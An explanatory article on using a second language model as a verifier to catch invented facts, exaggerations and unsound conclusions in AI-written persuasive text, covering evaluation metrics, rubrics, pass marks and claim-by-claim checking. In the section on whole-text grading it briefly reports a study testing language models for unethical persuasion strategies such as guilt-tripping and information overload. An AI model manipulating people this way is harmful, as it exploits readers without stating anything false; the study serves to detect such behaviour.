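# Using a second language model to check AI-written persuasive text for factual errors and unsound claims

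## What a verifier checks and how its scores are tested

A language model is a program that produces text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. Companies, charities and political campaigns can use one to write advertisements, fundraising appeals and arguments for a cause. This text can contain invented facts (called hallucinations), exaggerated figures and conclusions that the evidence does not support. Human reviewers can catch these faults, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers and companies have begun to use a second language model to check the text. The model that writes the text is called the generator, and the model that reads and grades it is called the verifier, or often an LLM judge in the literature.

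Researchers disagree about how a verifier should work. Some give it the whole text with a list of criteria and ask for one grade. Others split the text into individual statements and have the verifier check each one against evidence. A third group takes a more statistical approach, treating the grades as biased measurements and correcting them with a smaller number of human judgments. All of them must first decide what counts as a fault, and then how to test whether the verifier catches it.

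### Errors, liberties and unsound conclusions

Take an invented example. A charity gives a generator two facts: a trial of bed nets in 412 villages found 14% fewer malaria cases, and a net costs $5. These facts are the source record, the material the generator has to keep to. The charity asks for a letter to donors and gets this:

> Our nets, tested in 412 villages, are proven to cut malaria by nearly a fifth. They have already saved thousands of children, and each net costs about as much as a cup of coffee.

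The number of villages is right. The sentence about the children is a factual error, which is a statement that contradicts the source record or the world, or that the generator made up. The trial counted malaria cases, and the record has no figure for deaths.

"Proved" and "nearly a fifth" are harder to classify. One trial found a reduction, and the generator presented that finding as certain. It also changed 14%, which is about a seventh, to "nearly a fifth". Distortions like these, which stop short of plain falsehood, are liberties, as are dropped caveats and convenient rounding. A strict editor might well call "nearly a fifth" false. There is no natural cutoff between generous rounding and a wrong number, so someone has to choose one.

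An argument as a whole is sound if its conclusions follow from true premises and it has no misleading omissions. Suppose the charity deletes the mention of children, restores the 14% figure and replaces "proved" with "found". Every sentence is now accurate, so a verifier that checked them one at a time would find no errors. A donor might still conclude that $5 buys a village a 14% cut in malaria, although the record gives only the price of one net, not how many nets a village needed or what it cost to deliver them.

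### Faithful to the record, or true

A verifier can check the letter against the source record or against facts about the world, and the two checks can give different results. A text is faithful if the record supports everything in it. It is factually correct if its statements are true, wherever the generator got them. "Hallucination" has been used for both kinds of failure. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for such failures, proposes reserving that term for inconsistency with a model's input or training data, and using "factuality" for agreement with established world knowledge.

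The record doesn't support the coffee comparison, since it never mentions coffee, but the comparison may be true because it is about right in an expensive city. In *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) deliberately produced a very similar sentence at the travel company Expedia by having a model add outside facts to accurate summaries. The model added that a booking total of 1,078.84 Canadian dollars was roughly the price of a new iPhone 14. They call this an extrinsic hallucination, which the source cannot confirm but which need not be false. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source.

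*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference between faithfulness and correctness with two exact rules. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is faulty if any of its claims lacks support in the reference text. Under the correctness rule, it is faulty only if the reference contradicts a claim, or if a specific claim such as a date, name or number is untrue. Both rules pass a correct answer with no added detail, and both fail a wrong answer or a correct one with a false detail added. A correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks fails the faithfulness rule but passes the correctness rule.

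That one disagreement had a large effect. People labelled 900 answers to quiz-style questions for factual correctness, and seven LLM judges graded the same answers under prompts built on one rule or the other. On 300 answers from one small model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 under the faithfulness prompt and 20 under the correctness prompt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 27 and 17, so the two models applied the same faithfulness wording very differently. In a further test on the smaller GPT-5-mini, a longer and more structured prompt made no detectable difference when the rule stayed the same.

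These were short factual answers, and Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target when a text summarises given evidence. A charity letter is closer to such a summary. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026), which presents a benchmark of model-written persuasive text, also had its annotators judge faithfulness, meaning whether each generated sentence reflects the source without adding or altering facts.

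A letter can be faithful to the record and still be false, because the record itself may be wrong. If a clerk typed 14% where the trial had found 4%, a letter that repeated the 14% would be false, and only outside evidence could reveal the error. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines fact verification as comparing a claim with trusted outside evidence, no matter who or what wrote the claim. Hallucination detection, as the paper defines it, can also use signals from inside the generator, such as its uncertainty over each word, but these aren't available to a verifier that has only the finished letter.

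### Two jobs for labelled examples

Labelled examples are texts that a person has already marked as acceptable or faulty. They are needed both to show the verifier how a fair comparison differs from a stretched one and to test whether it can tell the two apart in new letters.

A labelled example in the verifier's prompt is called a demonstration. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide, includes a prompt with demonstrations from work for the software company Honeycomb, where a model turned plain-English requests into database queries. The prompt gives background on the query language and grading guidelines, then worked examples, each with the user's request, the generated query, an expert's written critique and a verdict. For the charity, a demonstration might pair the phrase "nearly a fifth" with a fail and the comment that 14% is about a seventh. A prompt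 with several demonstrations is called a few-shot prompt, and few-shot calibration means using those demonstrations to set how harshly or leniently the verifier grades.

Developers also use human-labelled examples to test the verifier. These examples, called the test set, stay out of the prompt. The verifier grades them without seeing the labels, and the developers count how often its grades match the labels.

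An example included in the verifier's prompt should not also be used to test it. If the prompt contains the malaria letter and its verdict, the verifier can copy the verdict, so a correct grade for that letter is no evidence that it will grade the next one correctly. Test texts can also influence the prompt without appearing in it. A developer who tries thirty wordings and keeps the one that scores best on the test set has fitted the prompt to those texts. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) measured this effect on models of the GPT-3 generation. Prompts that researchers chose without extra labelled data scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best prompt, which they could identify only from held-out results. Earlier work had used held-out results to choose prompts and so had overestimated what the models could do with a few examples.

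*AI Evals*, from hamel.dev, recommends splitting 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure into three sets. Developers may put 10 to 20% in the verifier's prompt, use 40 to 45% to test and revise it repeatedly, and keep the rest untouched until one final test. For a verifier that gives graded scores, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to tune the pass mark on labelled data separate from the set they use to judge the verifier.

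### Counting catches and false alarms

Suppose the charity has a test set of 200 letters. Its experts find 40 faulty and 160 acceptable. The verifier flags 36 letters, including 28 that the experts found faulty.

| | Experts: faulty | Experts: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier flags | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| Verifier passes | 12 | 152 | 164 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate in many papers, is the share of faulty letters that the verifier flags (28 of 40, or 0.70). Specificity is the share of acceptable letters that it passes (152 of 160, or 0.95). Precision is the share of flagged letters that are faulty (28 of 36, or 0.78). Accuracy is the share of all letters on which the verifier and the experts agree (28 plus 152, out of 200, or 0.90).

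An accuracy of 0.90 is only 0.10 above what a program would score by passing every letter. Such a program would agree with the experts on the 160 acceptable letters but catch none of the unacceptable ones. *Build an expert judge*, part of Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, warns of the same problem with a "lazy judge" that scores 90% because 90% of its test items are fine.

Cohen's kappa makes an allowance for this. It measures agreement beyond what chance would give, and *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applies it to LLM judges in its standard form:

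κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the verifier and the experts would agree if each flagged letters at random, at their own overall rate. The verifier flags 18% of letters and the experts 20%, so both would flag the same letter 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.036 of the time and both would pass it 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.656 of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.692. The observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or about 0.68. The program that passes every letter has a kappa of 0.

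Chrome for Developers asks for agreement of at least 0.61 between human experts before anyone builds a verifier on their labels. In *Judge's Verdict*, pairs of humans averaged 0.80. The invented verifier therefore agrees with the experts reasonably well, though less closely than the people in that study agreed with one another. Agreement also depends on the criterion. In the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4's kappa on the same 300 answers rose from 0.31 to 0.78 when the prompt asked it to judge correctness instead of faithfulness.

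Kappa also varies with the share of faulty texts. If the same verifier checked 2,000 letters of which only 100 were faulty, with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, it would catch 70 faulty letters and raise 95 false alarms. Precision would fall from 0.78 to 0.42 and kappa from 0.68 to about 0.50. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results because its validation sets were heavily lopsided.

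Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy instead, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity. It is 0.825 for the 200 letters and 0.50 for the program that passes everything, and neither figure depends on how common faults are. In a real case they give, 83 of 1,000 items broke a rule. One judge missed 20 of the 83 and the other missed 36. The second judge had the higher accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85, because it raised fewer false alarms among the many harmless items. It also had the higher F1, a popular average of precision and sensitivity that ignores correctly passed items. The first judge had the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 against 0.75.

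Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.65 here. It shows what fraction of a real difference between two generators' fault rates appears in the verifier's flag rates. If one generator writes faulty letters 20% of the time and another 40%, this verifier will flag 18% and 31% of their letters, respectively. The real gap of 20 points shrinks to 13, which is 0.65 of its size. Statistical correction is meant to undo that shrinkage.

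Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the rate of missed faults and the rate of false alarms, but a missed fault may matter more to a charity. An editor can deal with a false alarm in a few minutes, whereas the charity could lose its reputation over an invented claim about dead children. hamel.dev's advice is to track the two rates separately and to prioritise sensitivity, the share of faults caught, where a miss would be serious. That suits such a case better than any single number.

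These figures are estimates, and those for faulty texts rest on few cases. If measured sensitivity is 0.70 on 40 faulty letters, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.82 (a 95% interval). Chrome for Developers suggests a final test of 15 to 20 fresh examples. If a fifth of those are faulty, that is three or four texts, and catching one more by luck raises measured sensitivity by at least 25 percentage points. hamel.dev recommends 30 to 50 examples each of faulty and sound texts, which is a more sensible minimum.

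### Good ranking, wrong scale

Many verifiers give a score, from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100, and someone else sets the pass mark. Two further measures, correlation and AUC, apply to such scores. Correlation measures how closely the verifier's scores rise and fall with human scores. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Pearson's version uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only their order. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen good text outscores a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Su and colleagues emphasise AUC because it measures ranking without depending on a pass mark.

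That independence also limits both measures. A verifier might give every acceptable letter between 90 and 95 points and every faulty one between 80 and 85. Its AUC would be 1, the maximum, but with a pass mark of 70 it would accept every faulty letter, so its sensitivity would be 0. This is an extreme case of leniency, the tendency to accept text that people would reject. A pass mark of 87 would fix this, but nobody could know that without labelled examples.

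Real verifiers have come close to this. Jing and colleagues took 51 accurate five-sentence summaries and replaced the sentences one by one with versions that contradicted the source. GPT-4's average grade, on a scale where 5 means highly faithful, fell from 4.90 to 1.06. The grade from Claude 3 Haiku, a small model of that time, fell from 5.00 to 4.65. The direction was right, and yet summaries with no accurate sentence left still averaged close to full marks. (Averages cannot show how well Haiku ranked individual summaries, so its AUC may have been poor too.)

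*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared twelve models as essay graders. All twelve had similar correlations with human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. But on a Brazilian school-exam scale of 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient models scored the same essays 219 points apart. Moving from one version of a model to the next shifted scores by as much as 133 points, so a developer who sets a pass mark for one version has to check it again after every update. A judge can also get the size of a difference wrong. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge ranked programs much as a human rater did, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but reported a gap between the better and worse versions 2.8 times as large as the human's. That comparison used one rater and 20 pairs.

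A wrong scale is easier to repair than a poor ranking. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-marked essays were enough to remove most of the error that rescaling can remove. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tried 17 ways of mapping judges' scores onto human ones. Most of them cut the error significantly, but the median rank correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.494. Most common methods cannot reverse the order of two texts, because the text with the higher original score never gets the lower new score. If a verifier scores the malaria letter above an honest one, these methods will not put the honest letter first.

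Correlation also depends on who supplied the human scores. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups of people. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowd's combined ratings were reliable, so carelessness does not seem to explain the gap, and a panel of three experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. Using a judge 64 times larger did not close the gap either. A charity could therefore report very different correlations for the same verifier and letters, depending on whether malaria researchers or ordinary donors labeled the letters.

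## Grading the whole text at once on a rubric

Grading the whole letter at once is the simplest approach. It needs one model call per letter, and the developer doesn't have to build anything to split the text into claims or search for evidence.

Whole-text grading can also catch faults that no single sentence contains, such as the corrected malaria letter's suggestion that $5 protects a whole village. The same is true of faults in tone. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models for 15 unethical persuasion strategies, including guilt-tripping, playing on a person's sense of identity and overwhelming them with information. A writer can use all of these without making a false statement, so checking facts would not reveal them.

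Grading the whole text at once saves time, but in one comparison it was also more lenient. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of judge on FaithDial, a benchmark of dialogue replies labelled for faithfulness to a source. One used a whole-text prompt based on G-Eval, a grading method from 2023, and the other worked through a checklist. Across three sizes of judge model, the whole-text prompt took 109 to 155 seconds to grade 3,507 replies, and the checklist took 162 to 255. The whole-text prompt passed 94 to 98% of the faithful replies, but only 29 to 37% of the replies it passed were faithful. The checklist passed fewer of the faithful replies (65 to 86%), but 42 to 70% of the replies it passed were faithful.

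These figures imply that at most 30% of the replies were faithful, which partly explains the low share. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report results for only one cutoff, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a higher one might have made the whole-text judge less lenient. In a separate run, they found only a small gap between a whole-text judge and one that verified individual claims. The largest judge model had an F1 of 0.599 when judging the whole text and 0.614 when verifying individual claims.

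### What the prompt contains

A typical prompt contains the source record, the text, the rubric and instructions for formatting the answer. Many developers add worked examples, although these can also shift the grades.

The verifier should have the same facts as the generator. CuratorKIT (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for generating and filtering training data, stores the source passage with every text that a model writes from it. Searching for a suitable passage afterwards may turn up the wrong one. On FaithDial, the largest judge had an F1 of 0.614 with the original passage and 0.590 with a retrieved one, but the smallest judge did slightly better with the retrieved passage (0.514 against 0.494).

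For persuasive text, the record should include facts the writer would rather leave out. Liu and colleagues gave their judge a description of the true situation behind each conversation. In one, a financial adviser sells a retirement plan, and the description states that the projected returns are inflated. Without the description, the judge would have only a confident sales pitch to grade.

*Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge for cases where there is no source to check against, so it relies on what the model already knows. That may be enough to check which country hosted an Olympic Games, but not how many villages were in a charity's own trial.

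### From reasons to a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. The verifier's reasons can therefore affect its grade only if it writes them first. Otherwise, they can only justify a grade it has already given. *AXIS* (2025), which presents a system for explaining anomalies in time series, uses a judge prompt with a step-by-step analysis followed by a score from 1 to 5. A GPT-4o prompt in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) has the opposite order, with two scores on the first line and a short explanation below.

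Yang and colleagues' judge writes out its criteria and an analysis before giving a score from 1 to 10. On trivia questions it reached an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.56 for a simpler method in which a model estimates whether its own answer is right. The two prompts differed in several ways, so writing the analysis before the score may explain little of that gain. Further training raised the judge's AUC to 0.86.

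A rubric can also produce several scores. Yang and colleagues define the final score as a weighted average over criteria that the judge selects for each question. In their example, the judge grades the answer "Norway" to a question about where the 1948 Winter Olympics took place. The correct answer is Switzerland. The judge gave factual grounding a weight of 60%, and temporal consistency and semantic precision 20% each. It found no direct problem with temporal consistency, yet its final score was 1 out of 10. If it had given temporal consistency a 9, the lowest score in the rubric's top band, and the other two criteria a 1, the average would have been 2.6. The judge seems to have given an overall impression instead of calculating the average. A developer who wants a weighted average should collect the separate scores and calculate it in code.

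In this case the 1 was the better answer, because clear writing doesn't correct a wrong country. Averaging the scores would let good prose make up for an invented death toll, so facts need their own score. Results from Bhattacharjee and colleagues support this. Their general quality judge, which had no access to the source, passed only 14 to 45% of the faithful replies on FaithDial. On newly generated text, the quality and grounding checks mostly rejected different texts. Only 23 to 32% of the texts rejected by at least one check were rejected by both.

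The same verifier may give a letter a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. In Yang and colleagues' tests on four sets of questions, going from one run to five raised AUC by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points, while going from five to ten added almost nothing. Time per answer rose from 0.23 seconds to 1.13 with five runs. They also give a bound for K independent runs on the 1 to 10 scale:

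chance that the average is off by u or more ≤ 2 × exp(−2Ku² / 81)

By this bound, 38 runs are enough to bring the average within two points of its target with 95% confidence. With five runs the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The bound covers the worst case, and real scores usually vary far less. The target is the model's own long-run average, which may differ from the correct score. If a verifier scores the text too high on every run, averaging more runs reduces the random variation but doesn't correct the error.

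G-Eval gets a finer score from a single run by using the model's token probabilities. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method, the model first writes a detailed set of evaluation steps. A program then reads the probability that the model assigns to each possible grade and calculates

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

with the five probabilities scaled to sum to 1. A verifier that puts 0.1 on grade 2, 0.6 on grade 3 and 0.3 on grade 4 gives a score of 3.2. Another letter might also have 3 as its likeliest grade but score 2.8, so the method separates texts that would otherwise tie. The last step divides the score by 5. The lowest possible result is then 0.2, not 0, and a cutoff of 0.5 corresponds to 2.5, which is below the middle grade. A developer could easily set a lenient pass mark this way by accident.

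The probabilities also depend on the reasons the verifier has just written. *G-VEval* (2024), which adapts the method to image and video captions, defines the full expected score as an average over all the reasons the judge might give. A single run covers only one set of reasons, which was enough in the G-VEval experiments because the score hardly varied between sets. Where the score does vary, a developer needs repeated runs in addition to the token probabilities. Developers can also fall back on repeated runs when a model's provider does not reveal those probabilities.

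### Published scales and their cutoffs

Published rubrics differ in how strict the judge is meant to be. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) trained models to make fewer factual errors and had GPT-4o-mini grade the results from 0 to 10. They told the judge that it was "NOT a harsh critic" and should give credit for correct answers. When they used the same model to label training data, they told it to be extremely strict and to fail anything vague, incomplete or unverifiable. The malaria letter's coffee comparison would fail under the strict prompt but might well pass under the mild one. Liu and colleagues also wanted a strict judge and told it not to miss any unethical strategy.

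| | Scale | Middle of the scale | Cutoff | Basis for the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1 to 10 | 6: noticeable but non-critical hallucinations | None | Results use AUC |
| Chaduvula and colleagues | 0 to 10 | 4–5: noticeable problems | Under 5 counts as hallucinated | Wording of the rubric |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, CuratorKIT | 0 to 1 | No verbal grades | 0.7 | Default setting |
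| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, FaithDial study | 0 to 1 | No verbal grades | 0.8 | Fixed in advance |
| Liu and colleagues | 0 to 2 | 1: ambiguous, or judge not confident | None | Each strategy keeps its grade |

None of these cutoffs was justified by data. Chaduvula and colleagues come closest to giving a reason, arguing that scores of 4 or below mean noticeable errors or worse. But their rubric gives 4 and 5 the same description, even though a text with a 5 passes and a text with a 4 fails. On a sample of texts, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings, which supports the ranking but not the pass mark. For one model, Qwen3-8B, training cut the share of answers below 5 from 42% to 8%. The average score also rose, from 5.26 to 7.90, so the answers did improve by this judge's standards, but the fivefold drop depends on the cutoff.

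Yang and colleagues reported AUC, which doesn't require a pass mark, but they still needed one to decide which answers were correct. Following earlier work, they counted an answer as correct if an automatic measure of its similarity to a reference answer was above 0.5. When they trained and tested with two other definitions of a correct answer, the AUC on the same trivia questions was 0.80 and 0.89 instead of 0.86.

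Their rubric is the most detailed of the group and has separate criteria for facts and logic, so the corrected malaria letter could score 9 or 10 for its facts and much less for its reasoning. On the factual criterion, a statistic that is off by less than 5% belongs in the 6 to 8 band, and a larger error belongs in the 3 to 5 band. The rubric does not specify whether the 5% means percentage points or a share of the true figure. A letter that turned 14% into 18% would be off by 4 percentage points, which fits the higher band, or by 29% of the true figure, which fits the lower one. The wording is also inconsistent, because a 6 on the overall scale allows "noticeable" hallucinations, while noticeable errors score 3 to 5 on the factual criterion.

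The middle grade on the scale used by Liu and colleagues records the judge's doubt about whether a strategy is present, so the scale has no clear grade for a strategy that is certainly present but mild. A rubric should score severity and confidence separately.

### What happens to rejected text

A developer can discard a rejected text, send it to an editor or have the generator try again. CuratorKIT logs a reason and a score for each rejection, then attempts a repair. If the grounding score was 0.5 or more, it first has the generator rewrite the text with less randomness. If the score was lower, it starts with a stricter prompt that confines the generator to the source. In the FaithDial team's tests on generated question-and-answer pairs, this kind of approach recovered 73% of the largest generator's rejected texts, while simply retrying up to five times recovered 35%. With the smallest generator,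 the figures were 33% and 25%.

Repair lowered the quality of the texts. Of those that passed the grounding check after repair, 45 to 51% then failed the quality check, compared with 23 to 28% of those that passed at the first attempt. Correcting a charity's letter might likewise make it accurate but no longer persuasive.

Repeated attempts also give the verifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a verifier misses 30% of faulty letters, and the generator writes an original and five rewrites, all faulty. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of the six is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. Real rewrites often remove the fault, and mistakes on similar texts tend to repeat, so the true figure would differ. Still, a charity should limit the number of attempts and have people check a sample of the letters that passed only after a rewrite.

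### Two checks on persuasive text

Most of the results so far come from short answers and dialogue. Two studies applied rubrics to persuasive text, and people did the grading in one of them. For *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, two trained annotators independently graded 400 English texts written by language models. They gave each text a yes or no on three criteria: whether it kept to the facts of its source, was persuasive, and followed the instructions for that type of text. A text counted as valid only if both annotators said yes to all three, and 88.2% of the texts met that standard. On the two criteria that concern persuasion, 97.7% did.

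Most of the failures were therefore factual, and most of those were minor deviations. Averaging the three criteria would have hidden this. The annotators also checked short factual summaries of the source texts, and their guidelines for that task list several errors that a charity could include in its own rubric. One is generalising from a single case. For example, if the source reports that one man fainted after a vaccination, a summary may not state that "people fainted". Others are presenting an opinion as a fact and changing the meaning by leaving out a main fact.

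Liu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. It read whole conversations and graded each of the 15 strategies as 0 (not used), 1 (ambiguous) or 2 (clearly used), with a short rationale for every grade. Doctoral students in computer science then reviewed the grades, with two students checking each one, and confirmed 92.6% of them. Most disagreements were about how strongly the graded model had used a strategy rather than whether it had used one.

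That result is encouraging, but the reviewers saw the judge's grade before deciding on their own, which may have biased them towards agreeing with it, especially in borderline cases. The figure also covers all 15 strategies in every conversation. If most strategies are absent from most conversations, many of the confirmed grades will be zeros that were easy to assign. A better test would have reviewers grade the conversations without seeing the judge's output, and would report agreement separately for the strategies they found.

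### A five-grade scale for liberties

The scale below measures departures from the source record, and an anchor sentence illustrates each grade. The anchors are about a different invented charity, so that the verifier can't grade the malaria letter just by matching phrases. In this charity's record, a one-year study of 38 schools found that attendance was 9% higher with free lunches.

| Grade | Meaning | Anchor sentence |
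|---|---|---|
| 1 | No liberty | "In a one-year study of 38 schools, attendance was 9% higher with free lunches." |
| 2 | Rounding or colour that would not change a donor's view | "In nearly 40 schools, attendance was almost a tenth higher with free lunches." |
| 3 | Correct figures, but the evidence sounds stronger than it is | "Free lunches are proven to raise attendance by 9%." |
| 4 | A changed figure, wider scope or omission that could change a donor's decision | "Free lunches raise attendance by an eighth." |
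| 5 | No longer a liberty: false or invented | "Free lunches have helped thousands of pupils to graduate." |

The claims in the malaria letter range from 1 to 5 on the scale. The figure of 412 villages gets a 1. The coffee comparison gets a 2 because it is roughly right in some places and the letter needs some way to make $5 vivid. "Proven" gets a 3. "Nearly a fifth" gets a 4 because, even if a donor takes it to mean 19%, it overstates the 14% reduction by more than a third. The invented claim that the nets have saved thousands of children gets a 5. These grades average 3, which makes the letter look mediocre, but the invented claim makes it unacceptable. The letter should get the grade of its worst fault, which is a 5.

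If the charity deletes the sentence about children, the letter's grade becomes 4. If it also corrects "proven" and "nearly a fifth", no sentence is worse than a 2. The letter as a whole would still get a 4 if it left donors believing that $5 buys a village a 14% reduction, provided the verifier can recognise the implication.

The charity still has to choose a cutoff. Suppose it has 40 faulty letters and 160 acceptable ones that are not in its test set. Rejecting everything graded 3 or worse catches 34 of the faulty letters but also rejects 16 acceptable ones. Rejecting everything graded 2 or worse catches 38 but also rejects 60 acceptable ones. If missing a faulty letter does as much harm as 10 false alarms, the first cutoff is slightly better, with total harm equal to 76 false alarms against 80 for the second. If missing one does as much harm as 20 false alarms, the second is clearly better,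 at 100 against 136.

A verifier that grades the whole text can also identify the faulty passages, which addresses critics' objection that a single number doesn't show an editor which sentence failed. A 5 alone for the malaria letter, for example, could reflect a problem with the villages, the percentage or the children. CuratorKIT's judge lists the unsupported claims along with its score. A charity can also require the verifier to quote the worst passage and the relevant line of the record before it gives a grade, and a simple program can check that both quotations match their sources.

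This answers most of the objection, though quoting one fault does not show that the rest of the letter is sound. Omissions are harder to handle because there may be nothing to quote. In the corrected letter, the verifier would have to state the conclusion a donor is likely to draw and point out that the letter omits how many nets a village needs.

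## Checking the text claim by claim against evidence

In claim-by-claim checking, the verifier lists the factual statements in the text, looks up evidence for each one and gives each its own verdict. The editor can see which statement failed and which evidence it conflicts with, and can overrule one bad verdict without discarding the rest. An editor who gets only a grade and the worst passage of a letter has to trust the verifier about every other sentence.

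Giving each claim a separate verdict also lets users measure error rates. A charity that sends 500 letters containing 4,000 claims can work out what share of the claims failed, whether percentages fail more often than prices, and whether a new generator does better than the old one. These results are much easier to act on than a drop in the average grade from 4.1 to 3.8.

Checking each claim separately doesn't guarantee a more accurate verifier. On FaithDial, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that their largest judge barely improved when it verified individual claims. But FaithDial's dialogue replies are short, so a judge reading a whole reply has few claims to overlook, whereas a two-page letter has many more.

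Most systems of this kind derive from FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues published in 2023. It breaks a model-written biography into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information, checks them against Wikipedia and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, a 2024 method from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. Its model also rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, and drops claims irrelevant to the question. More recent work on persuasive text uses similar methods to check property listings against a database and political arguments against the web.

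### The malaria letter, one claim at a time

In the first step, extraction, a model lists every statement in the letter that evidence could confirm or refute. Each statement has to be self-contained, because the verifier may see it without the rest of the letter. For example, the model rewrites "They have already saved thousands of children" as "The charity's nets have already saved thousands of children". It leaves out an appeal such as "please give today", which contains no factual claim to check.

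The verifier then looks for evidence, in this case in the two facts of the source record, and gives a verdict on each claim.

| Claim | Evidence in the record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The nets were tested in 412 villages. | A trial in 412 villages | Supported |
| The nets cut malaria by nearly a fifth. | 14% fewer cases | Contradicted, on a strict reading |
| The reduction is proven. | One trial | Overstated |
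| The nets have saved thousands of children. | None | Unsupported |
| A net costs about as much as a cup of coffee. | $5 a net, nothing about coffee | Unsupported, but possibly true |

This list depends on accurate extraction. A less careful extractor might shorten the first sentence to "The nets cut malaria by nearly a fifth", dropping the word "proven" before the verifier could check it. Extractors can also miss implied claims. "Our nets, tested in 412 villages" implies that the trial used the charity's own nets, but the record mentions only a trial of bed nets. If the trial used another make, the letter presents another product's result as the charity's own, and a verifier that checks only the number of villages will miss the error.

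The record here contains only two facts, so the verifier can read all of it every time. With a 90-page trial report or the open web, a search has to pick out the relevant passages, and it can pick the wrong ones. A search for bed nets that have saved thousands of children would probably find good evidence about bed nets in general, which the verifier could mistake for evidence about this charity. If the charity never published its trial, a web search would find no evidence for the claim about 412 villages, and the verifier may reject it even though it is true.

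A verifier therefore needs a separate verdict for missing evidence, because finding none on the web may only mean that the search failed. It also needs a verdict for claims that take liberties with the evidence, such as "nearly a fifth", which would otherwise have to be labeled "supported" or "contradicted".

Extraction and verification errors compound. If the extractor picks up 90% of false claims and the verifier rejects 80% of those, the system catches 72%. Extraction errors are harder to spot than bad verdicts, because an editor can't tell from the list of verdicts that a claim is missing.

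### Adding up the verdicts

The simplest total is the one FActScore uses:

share supported = supported claims / all claims

For the malaria letter this is 1 / 5, or 0.20. If the extractor merges "proven" into the claim about a fifth, the share becomes 1 / 4, or 0.25. Two verifiers that split text differently will therefore give different shares even when they agree about every fact.

A writer can also raise the share by padding. If the charity adds five true statements about malaria and mosquitoes, the letter's score rises from 0.20 to 0.60, and the invented claim about children is still there. SAFE's scoring also gives credit for the number of supported facts, up to a target the developer sets. That makes sense for answers to questions, where readers want detail, but in a fundraising letter it would reward the padding.

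The share is useful for comparing generators over hundreds of texts. For deciding whether a charity can send one letter, it is safer to use the rule from the five-grade scale, which gives the letter the grade of its worst claim. But under that rule, even a verifier that is rarely wrong about single claims can hold back many accurate letters. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of true claims and its mistakes are independent. A letter with five claims, all true, then has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, and a letter with 20 true claims has a 46% chance.

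There are also two ways to average accuracy over many texts. Suppose one letter makes 2 claims, another makes 18, and each contains one false claim. Pooling the claims gives 18 accurate out of 20, or 90%. Averaging the two letters' accuracy rates, 50% and 94%, gives 72%. Pooling gives more weight to texts with more claims, so a report should state which method it uses.

### Property listings and a supplied record

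Claim checking is easiest when the record is a table of facts. *AI Realtor* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes home listings from data on the American property site Zillow. About 100 Illinois residents who knew the Chicago market compared its listings with others, and its listings won about 70% of their comparisons with those by human estate agents. The May 2026 version of the paper describes in detail how the team checked that the listings were also faithful to the data.

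They divide the facts about a home into two groups. Price, living area, number of bedrooms and number of bathrooms have to be exactly right. The address and the "home insights", short tags such as "lake views" or "private balcony", only have to be roughly right. Each group has its own score:

exact score = Σ h(x) / H

loose score = Σ (s(x) / 10) / S

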